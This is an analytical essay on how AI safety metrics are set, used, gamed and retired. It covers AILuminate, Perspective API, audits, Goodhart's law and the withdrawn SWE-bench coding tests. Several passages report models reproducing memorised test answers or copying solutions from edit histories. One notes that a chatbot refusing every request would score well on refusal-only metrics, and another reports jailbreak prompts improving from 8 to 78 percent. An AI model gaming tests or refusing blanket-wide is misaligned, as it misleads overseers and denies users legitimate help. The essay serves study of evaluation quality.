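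The threshold can also capture models that pose little risk. A developer could use 10²⁵ operations to train a model that turns out to be mediocre or to have few dangerous abilities. As computing gets cheaper, more such models will exceed the threshold.

The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024, recommending them as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination. The Act allows for this. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it after considering factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold. These provisions correct some of the proxy's errors, but they require the judgements about capability that the threshold was meant to avoid. A small developer's unusually dangerous model might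 also go unnoticed until someone tests it.

### What the Code of Practice asks of a test

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols exist. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, offers a way to comply in the meantime. Signing it is voluntary, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act.

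The Code calls for signatories to use methods suited to each risk, such as question sets, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations, and doesn't prescribe a benchmark. It therefore allows evidence from several measurement traditions, and it calls for evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible.

Internal validity means the result is sound within the test. Suppose an evaluator repeatedly asks a model to break into a simulated company network, and the model fails every time. If the model never had a working connection to the network, the score of zero doesn't measure its ability. A test without that fault can still lack external validity, because a model might break into ten simple practice networks but fail against a real company whose staff notice the attack and respond.

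An evaluation can meet all three demands without settling whether a model is safe enough to release. The Code lets signatories define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, with reasons that the Commission can examine. One developer might require extra safeguards when a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task, and another only when it multiplies that chance by five. If sound studies find that each developer's model triples the chance, only the first has to add safeguards.

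The Code also contains management rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the Code's eighth commitment, which requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The study draws on other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities. An auditor could use such a checklist at any signatory, whatever its models do, but would need different checklists for tests of cyberattack and biological weapons risks.

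A harmonised standard could eventually replace the Code as the main way to show compliance. But the Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, so it gives JTC 21 no mandate to write a standard for general-purpose models.

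## How companies and independent evaluators create standards by use

The international network of AI institutes recommends no particular benchmark, and the Commission hasn't asked for a standard on general-purpose models. Developers and buyers still want numbers, so they use measures that companies, universities and non-profits have already published.

An AI safety measure can become standard through use in four steps. Its makers release it, usually with data and code. Developers and researchers then report results on it, officials or regulators cite it, and finally someone takes it to a standards body. Only the last step involves a formal vote, and by then many people may want new results to remain comparable with their old ones.

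The steps don't always come in this order. Scale AI developed its chemistry test, DualChem, with NIST's AI centre, so the test had official backing from the start. FedScoop reports that Scale has run about 30 models on it and has held back the data so that models can't be trained on it.

### A toxicity score that belongs to Google

Perspective API, an online service that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, became a de facto standard without any vote. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to remove toxic text from training data in 29.

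The service was free, fast and simple, and people trusted Google and Wikimedia, which had developed it together. It also did better than academic models in realistic tests of hate-speech detection, although it still performed poorly. Path dependence later reinforced its use, because test suites included it and researchers had to use it to compare their results with earlier ones.

One of those tests is RealToxicityPrompts, which gives a model the beginning of a text and uses Perspective to score what the model writes next. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses it as an example of how a convenient measure comes to be accepted as truth. Researchers treat Perspective's scores as the standard for toxicity despite its known biases.

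Relying on one company's service made toxicity scores hard to compare over time. Jigsaw retrained the model behind its toxicity-scoring service without version numbers or a log of changes. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, Stanford's general collection of tests, although nobody had altered the language models.

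Researchers also used the service both to clean training data and to grade the resulting models, which makes its errors harder to notice. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A developer who filters training text with the service removes such harmless sentences. The trained model may then mention gay people less often, and the service will rate it as safer.

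Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can still study how it behaved, but nobody will be able to use it to score a new model. They conclude that a research field should build and govern its own measuring tools, which it could do through a consortium.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its tests of computing speed, founded a working group on AI safety at the end of 2023. The group's benchmark, AILuminate, tests how chatbots respond to prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 hazard categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual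 property, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health or law.

The group had published a trial version eight months earlier. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) warned readers not to use that version to judge any system, because it was only meant to show the method and attract comments.

| | Trial version, April 2024 | Version 1.0, December 2024 |
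|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories tested | 7 of 13 | 12 |
| Prompts | 43,090, built from templates | 24,000, from three suppliers |
| Prompts available to developers | All | The practice half |
| Systems in the results | Anonymous | Named |

While building the trial version, its makers found faults that could give people a false sense of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) says that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them. One of the changes was to keep the official test confidential so that developers can't tune their models to it. MLCommons draws 12,000 official prompts and 12,000 practice prompts at random from the same pool.

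A jury of several language models decides whether each answer breaks the rules, because a single judge might favour chatbots from its own developer. MLCommons keeps the jury's membership secret too, since a developer with the same judges could use them to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

### Grades that depend on other chatbots

AILuminate's score is the violation rate that the jury finds. MLCommons divides it by the rate of a reference system and turns the ratio into a grade:

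| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers unsafe |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two rates as the reference. This guarantees that at least two such models earn a grade of Good or better.

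Suppose the reference rate is 2 percent and a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 300 of the 12,000 prompts, or 2.5 percent. The ratio is 1.25, so the grade is Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 1 percent, the ratio rises to 2.5 and the same chatbot drops to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues think the reference will improve this way and raise expectations. A buyer who sees "Good" learns how a product compares with others, but not whether its failure rate is acceptable.

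The jury's mistakes also affect the grades, and Ghosh and colleagues consider them the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the jury to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. They argue that the reference system has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on the grades.

That correction is only partial. If the jury caught every unsafe answer but also flagged 3 percent of the safe ones, a chatbot with a true rate of 1 percent would score 4.0 percent, and a reference with a true rate of 2 percent would score 4.9 percent. The chatbot would get only a Good, based on the measured ratio of 0.8, when its true ratio of 0.5 qualifies for a Very Good. The top grade is more sensitive to false flags because it uses no reference. A perfectly safe chatbot would miss it if the jury wrongly flagged more than 12 of its 12,000 answers.

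Version 1.0 tests only single prompts, from imaginary users who know at most a few simple ways around a refusal. In a side study for the project, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of revision. A good grade is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist a determined attacker. MLCommons has since released a draft jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much less safe a system becomes under attack. Like the first trial version, the draft doesn't name the models tested.

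### Who builds it, and how far it has got

Anyone can join the AILuminate working group. Contributors to version 1.0 came from companies including NVIDIA, Meta, Google, Intel and Qualcomm, and from universities such as Stanford and Oxford. One came from the European Commission's AI Office. The three chairs work for Google, Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology. Google and Meta were also among the developers whose chatbots MLCommons graded first, and companies that sponsored the project could have their chatbots included. Outsiders have to trust MLCommons to keep the hidden prompts from members whose products it grades.

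The group made design decisions by consensus but held no public comment period, which ISO's and NIST's procedures would have provided. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) announced a French version two months after the English one.

MLCommons is also taking part in formal standardisation. According to MLCommons, two standards on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples. Because these are only examples, a laboratory can presumably follow either standard without running AILuminate. MLCommons is helping to write a third standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore proposed this standard and that the committee considered it in April 2026. MLCommons' partner on AILuminate, the AI Verify Foundation,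 is Singaporean, so Singapore's national standards body may favour the benchmark. But the proposal concerns how to test, and the committee could finish the standard without choosing any particular benchmark.

Customers could make AILuminate compulsory in practice before ISO decides anything. In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It plans a testing service for developers and a risk label for non-specialist managers, and it encourages organisations to refer to its benchmarks and labels when they assess suppliers. If enough large customers did so, a developer without a label would lose sales. AILuminate's overall grade pools the answers from all 12 hazards, so a label built on that grade alone would favour System B in the earlier example, despite its one very weak category. A buyer would have to look up the separate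 grades for each hazard to see that weakness.

By late 2026 the main examples had reached different steps:

| Measure | Maker | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective's toxicity score | Jigsaw (Google) | Common in research and test suites, about to close |
| HELM Safety | Stanford researchers | Released, with results that its makers produced |
| DualChem | Scale AI and NIST's AI centre | Released with official backing |
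| AILuminate | MLCommons | Examples in two ISO/IEC standards, work on a third |

METR's time horizon is widely quoted but has no comparable formal status.

### A few benchmarks, unevenly used

Few safety benchmarks are used to evaluate the leading models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by Paul Röttger and colleagues, who counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. As of March 2024, evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 of them. There seems to be no similar later count, since Yu and colleagues' review of 210 benchmarks examined their design, not who uses them.

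Kaiyom and colleagues also looked up which of 24 prominent models already had public results on the five benchmarks they had chosen for HELM Safety. Of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, only 17 had an up-to-date result, and 16 of those were for models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-4o, had no result at all. HELM Safety filled the gaps by running every benchmark on every model. These figures are two years old, but coverage still seems incomplete, because Reuel and colleagues found that a second party rarely reports a result for the same model and benchmark.

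Some concentration is useful, because people can compare models only if they use the same tests, but Branford and Kraft think money and reputation have too much influence over which tests get chosen. Anyone can publish a benchmark, but well-funded laboratories have the visibility to get others to use one, the computing power to do well on it and the products to profit from a high score. Smaller groups then work towards goals they didn't set, because their peers may not recognise anything else as progress. Borrowing from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, they call this a structural injustice, a harm that results from many individually defensible choices and doesn't require bad faith.

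Their case is mostly conceptual, and several of their examples concern tests of ability rather than safety, so it doesn't show how often money decides which safety benchmark becomes the standard. It also isn't independent of the study of Perspective, because Kraft helped write both. AILuminate illustrates one of their worries, that the standards of one culture can pass for universal ones. Its makers acknowledge that they wrote its rules and prompts in line with American norms. They later commissioned an Indian organisation, Tattle Civic Tech, to write 2,000 Hindi prompts with social workers, psychologists and journalists, because the original suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. This improved the prompts, but Tattle worked within hazard categories that others had defined.

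### The case for letting industry lead

The best argument for using an industry benchmark is that it is already available. MLCommons published graded results about a year after founding a working group, while an ISO/IEC project may take three years to reach its final vote. MLCommons proposes that ISO set broad objectives and that benchmarking organisations turn these into metrics and keep the metrics up to date.

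Companies also have expertise and access that outsiders lack. Their engineers see how chatbots fail in use, and the companies can run a test before they release a product. Ghosh and colleagues add that universities alone couldn't sustain the work. MLCommons had to pay three suppliers for prompts and two companies for human judgements of the answers, and it has to replace prompts as they age.

In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the consortium's founder, Peter Mattson, compared AI models with cars and planes, which also need industry-standard testing. MLCommons often cites the New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars on crash tests. According to MLCommons, the share of five-star cars in one large market rose from negligible to more than 86 percent over several decades. This is a good argument for publishing simple ratings, but a weaker one for leaving them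 to industry, because NHTSA, a government agency, started the first such programme.

### What an AI audit would cover

A benchmark can't show whether a company hides incidents or protects its models from theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed regular audits of the leading AI companies. The lead author works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. They would have access to confidential records, staff and the models' internal workings, and would assess the whole company, not just its released products.

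Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors need more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

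The levels measure how sure an auditor is, not how safe the company is. Suppose a level 1 audit of one developer finds nothing wrong, while a level 2 audit of another finds three serious faults. The second developer could still advertise the higher level. A buyer would have to read both reports, and even then might not know whether the first developer had fewer faults or a less thorough auditor.

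The proposal also leaves most of the measuring to the auditors. They would compare a company's practices with its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice, and define their own metrics instead of accepting the company's. This protects against companies picking flattering tests, but two auditors could judge the same model by different metrics unless someone standardises them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for one part of an auditor's evidence, the reported results of chemical and biological benchmarks. Its checklist, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, covers details such as which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active, how they graded the answers and how well people did on the same questions. Such details matter because developers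 sometimes change a published test. OpenAI turned one multiple-choice biology benchmark into open-ended questions, which made it harder and more realistic, but readers couldn't compare the scores directly with those from the original.

STREAM also asks developers to say which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, but it doesn't specify those results. One developer could set its limit at 60 percent and another at 90 percent, and both would satisfy this item. McCaslin and colleagues state explicitly that the checklist covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. Where details could help an attacker, they suggest that the developer show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

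### Demand for auditors before agreement on audits

American politicians have begun to create work for auditors through Illinois' SB 315, California's auditor law and a White House accord that the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police", is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

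Agreeing that a company should have an auditor is easier than agreeing on what the auditor should measure. If demand for audits comes before agreement on metrics, auditors will probably begin with documents they already have, such as the company's own safety policy or the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. MLCommons offers AILuminate to supply the metrics that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, and an audit firm with a deadline might well use it. KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, already backs the programme.

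Auditors could also write the rules themselves, perhaps through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body that sets standards for auditors, subject to the government's final approval, and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies.

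Whoever chooses the official metrics will draw on a small group of specialists. Percy Liang of Stanford is a chair of AILuminate and co-authored HELM Safety. Rishi Bommasani and METR's Chris Painter contributed to both STREAM and the audit proposal. Many of their co-authors on the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or would insure them, including Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, so their employers could gain from a rule requiring audits. They also know more than most people about what an audit can find, much as the car industry knew most about head injuries when NHTSA needed a metric.

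The more direct threat to independence is that the company usually chooses the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that developers now arrange outside assessments through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the assessments' timing, scope and publication. If a developer has one serious fault that any competent auditor has an 80 percent chance of finding, a single audit will miss it 20 percent of the time. But if the developer can hire five auditors in confidence and publish only the most favorable report, it has about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting a report that misses the fault, assuming the auditors' results are statistically independent.

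Brundage and colleagues propose standardising audit contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the AI industry, and look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Disclosure alone would have helped in a case that Branford and Kraft describe. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and then used it to advertise its o3 model, but neither OpenAI nor the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, disclosed the funding until o3 was announced. The two had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems.

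## How an official metric is gamed, revised or withdrawn

A developer that loses contracts over a poor safety score has a reason to raise the score, and there may be cheaper ways to do that than making the product safer. A metric that accurately tracked safety before anyone had a stake in it can therefore become less valid once it is official, even if the formula and test items stay the same.

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart claimed that a pattern in past data will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it monitors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes both claims and separates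 several mechanisms that people tend to lump together. Some require no dishonesty, because picking the highest scorers is enough to make a score misleading.

### Luck and gaming

Suppose a system's score S is the sum of its true quality Q and a random error e. Both are normally distributed around zero with the same variance, and neither depends on the other. A system scores 3. Since Q and e have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, neither should account for more of the 3 than the other on average. Their expected values must add up to 3, so each is 1.5. In general,

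expected Q = S × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(e))

If the error had only a third of the variance of true quality, the expected quality would be 2.25.

A buyer who picks the top scorer will usually get something worse than its score suggests, but the top scorer is still the right choice because a higher score implies higher expected quality. The buyer can also repeat the test with fresh errors, which should give a score of about 1.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it.

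The correction is less reassuring when a few errors are very large. If 1,000 systems have true qualities between −3 and 3, and a scoring fault adds 20 points to ten of them, those ten take the top ten places regardless of their quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect with normally distributed errors. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

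Gaming adds a term g to the score, the amount a developer gains by working on the score instead of the quality. The formula can't remove g, because g doesn't average to zero and varies with what each developer knows and is willing to do. Suppose an honest developer's system has a true quality of 2 and scores 2, while a rival's system has a true quality of 0 but scores 3 because the rival trained it on the test questions. The formula shrinks the scores to 1 and 1.5, so the worse system still ranks higher. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the rival's system has already learned the answers. Data from before the metric became official won't show how large g is, since developers had less reason to game the test then.

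New questions can expose memorised answers. If a model can solve 60 percent of a type of problem and has memorised the answers to half the published ones, it will score 80 percent on the published test and 60 percent on new problems of equal difficulty. But new questions don't help when a developer exploits a gap in the metric itself. For example, if a metric counts only refusals, a chatbot that refuses every request will also score well on new requests.

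### Two coding tests withdrawn in one year

SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability rather than safety, is a well-documented case of a popular AI test failing. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500. Each problem gives a model a real issue from an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether the model's code resolves it. OpenAI tracks coding progress under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities.

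On 23 February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82. The audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems make up 16 percent of it. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem never mentions, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. If no model could legitimately pass the 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9.

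There were also signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled when the software had gained an option that the hidden tests required but the problem didn't mention. OpenAI then used another model to test systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. This could have happened without anyone cheating, because the projects are public and many developers train on public code. The effect on the score is the same whether or not the exposure was deliberate, and running the test again doesn't remove it.

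OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also switched its public dashboard to the new test, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

In July OpenAI retracted that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review by software engineers put the number at 249. Some tasks' tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the total. Lax tests, lucky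 guesses or copied answers could explain such passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome of its audit of SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder, its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on that benchmark, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro, the agent's overall rating rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of one of Anthropic's agents. This doesn't make the audit wrong, and OpenAI had been just as critical of a benchmark it had built itself. But a regulator would want someone without a product in the ranking to check the findings.

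### If a law had cited either test

Suppose a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified. After OpenAI's audit, regulators would still have had to enforce a limit based on a test that its own maker had disowned. A developer facing a fine could have used the audit in court, much as car makers attacked the crash-test dummy. The law could also have treated equally capable models differently. A developer that carefully removed the test problems from its training data might have scored 78 percent and avoided the requirement, while a careless rival with an equally capable model scored 82 and had to comply. If the law had instead required a high score for sales to the government, the careless developer would have gained.

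Legislators couldn't simply have substituted SWE-bench Pro and kept the 80 percent limit, because that limit would have exempted every model when the best ones scored 23.3 percent. By the time they had agreed on a suitable limit, OpenAI might have retracted its support for SWE-bench Pro as well. OpenAI named no replacement in July, whereas the OECD had three revised procedures ready before it deleted the classical LD50 test.

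### Who retires a test

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose a procedure for retiring AI benchmarks. Their criteria for retirement include scores close to the maximum, leaked answers, frequent labelling errors and tasks that no longer matter. They cite a finding that 57 percent of the virology questions analysed in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, contained errors, which is a concern for anyone using those questions to assess biological risk.

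If a benchmark's faults are limited, its makers can correct or replace the affected items and issue a new version. Otherwise they should retire it. Either way, San Joaquin and colleagues want them to publish the reasons, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on interpreting old results. Outside bodies should also be able to act, because some makers abandon their benchmarks. The EU's AI Office, for example, could keep a list of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and require companies to update their published results. The benchmarks' makers could appeal. The proposal deliberately sets no numerical limits, so two bodies could apply the same criteria to the same benchmark and disagree.

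In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five people who had built safety benchmarks described what happens after publication. Four worked in industry and one at a university. The researchers found them mainly through their own professional networks and social media, interviewed each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026, and coded the transcripts for common themes.

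Only one of the five benchmark developers regularly updated his benchmark. He expected its prompts to leak into training data, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They knew that tests go out of date, but they lacked the money, the time or an incentive. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but gave up, partly because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it. Another needed new data that was hard to get. The participants in industry based their own companies' safety decisions on red-teaming, user logs and feedback, not on published benchmarks.

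The researchers interviewed five people from their own circles, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. Interviewees may also describe their work flatteringly, but that would probably make maintenance look better than it is. Li and colleagues find no established norms for when to revise or retire a safety benchmark. They suggest that bodies such as NIST collect information on how people use benchmarks and pass it to the benchmarks' makers.

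### Four ways to revise an official metric

An official body can't leave the maintenance of a metric to volunteers. It can organise revision in several ways, which differ in how fast they are, how well they preserve comparisons over time, and how well they resist capture, meaning control by the companies the metric is supposed to judge.

| Route | Speed | Comparability over time | Resistance to capture |
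|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review at ISO | Years | Good within an edition | Hard to take over, easy for a minority to block |
| Amendment of a law | Unpredictable, often years | Good until the amendment | Open debate, but strong lobbies for the old metric |
| Versioned guidance | Potentially months | Good if every result names its version | Depends on the independence of the staff |
| Private items renewed by a custodian | As fast as the custodian can write items | Requires tests that link old and new items | Hard to train on, but also hard for outsiders to check |

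ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, asking national bodies whether to confirm, revise or withdraw each one. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its publication. An ISO committee can start a revision early, but the new text must still be drafted and voted on. The voting rules that stop one company from rewriting a metric also let eight countries out of 30 block a revision, so a minority that favors a metric can keep it in place after it stops being useful.

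When only the legislature can revise a metric, anyone who benefits from the old number can try to stop the change, and even an uncontroversial correction has to wait until the legislature has time for it. Legislators can speed up revision by delegating it to an executive body, as the EU did when it let the Commission change the compute threshold for general-purpose models. Lobbyists will then concentrate on that body, where fewer people may be watching.

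A public institute can revise guidance without a ballot, which should make revision much faster, though NIST's apparently unfinished draft on automated benchmarks suggests that it isn't always fast. If the institute keeps the comments it receives private, outsiders can't tell whether a company's complaint prompted a change. A new version doesn't guarantee that people will stop using the old metric, as researchers' long attachment to BLEU shows.

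A custodian that keeps test items secret and replaces them regularly offers the best protection against memorised answers. In February OpenAI called for more privately written tests, while acknowledging that they take a lot of resources. Replacing the items makes it hard to compare results from different years. Suppose ten chatbots give unsafe answers to an average of 4 percent of the old prompts and 6 percent of the new ones. The new prompts are evidently harder, so a chatbot whose rate rises from 4 to 6 percent hasn't become less safe. The custodian can learn this only by running the same chatbots on both sets. It could also keep some prompts from year to year for comparison, but the longer it keeps them, the more likely they are to leak.

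Because the prompts are secret, the custodian could also favour a sponsor by choosing ones that the sponsor's chatbot handles well, and nobody outside would know. Independent reviewers with access to the prompts would reduce this risk, as would the appeals process that San Joaquin and colleagues recommend. Even an honest custodian can make earlier and later results incomparable by changing its instrument without saying so, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

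These routes can also be combined. A law could state the duty and name the body responsible for the test, guidance could set the protocol, and a custodian could replace the questions. Replacing a leaked question would then not require a vote in parliament. However, developers would know less in advance about what they have to pass, and a change of prompts could alter who has legal duties without any legislator's agreement.

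### Judging whether a standard worked

Revising a metric makes more sense if someone knows whether the previous version helped. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a concept paper that NIST commissioned and published in January, suggests a way to find out. NIST states that the paper doesn't necessarily reflect its views, and nobody has yet applied the approach to an AI standard.

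Evaluators would start with a theory of change, an explicit account of how the standard is supposed to work. It links inputs, such as experts' time, to the committee's activities, the published document, outcomes such as adoption, and finally goals such as trustworthy AI. Lane argues that counting documents isn't enough, because a standard has no value until people use it. Downloads, citations and surveys can give some idea of how many people use it.

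Evaluators would then estimate what would have happened without the standard. Suppose companies that adopt a testing standard for recruitment software cut the share of qualified applicants they wrongly reject from 12 to 7 percent, while other companies cut it from 11 to 9 percent over the same period. The adopters improved by five percentage points, but two of those points probably reflect improvements that were happening anyway, which leaves three for the standard. This calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally, which may be false for a voluntary standard because the companies that adopt it may already be more careful. Evaluators could also compare the standard with a rival, which is more useful to a body choosing between two metrics.

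Lane wants data collection to begin before the standard takes effect, since evaluators can't easily reconstruct a baseline later. Results may take years. Investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, though Lane thinks the pace of AI could shorten the wait.

The proposal is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. If evaluators judge a safety metric's success by scores on that same metric, gaming will look like progress. They would need a separate measure of harm, such as confirmed incidents that developers could not easily hide. The evaluation should also test Lane's claim that consensus standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably" increase innovation and trust.
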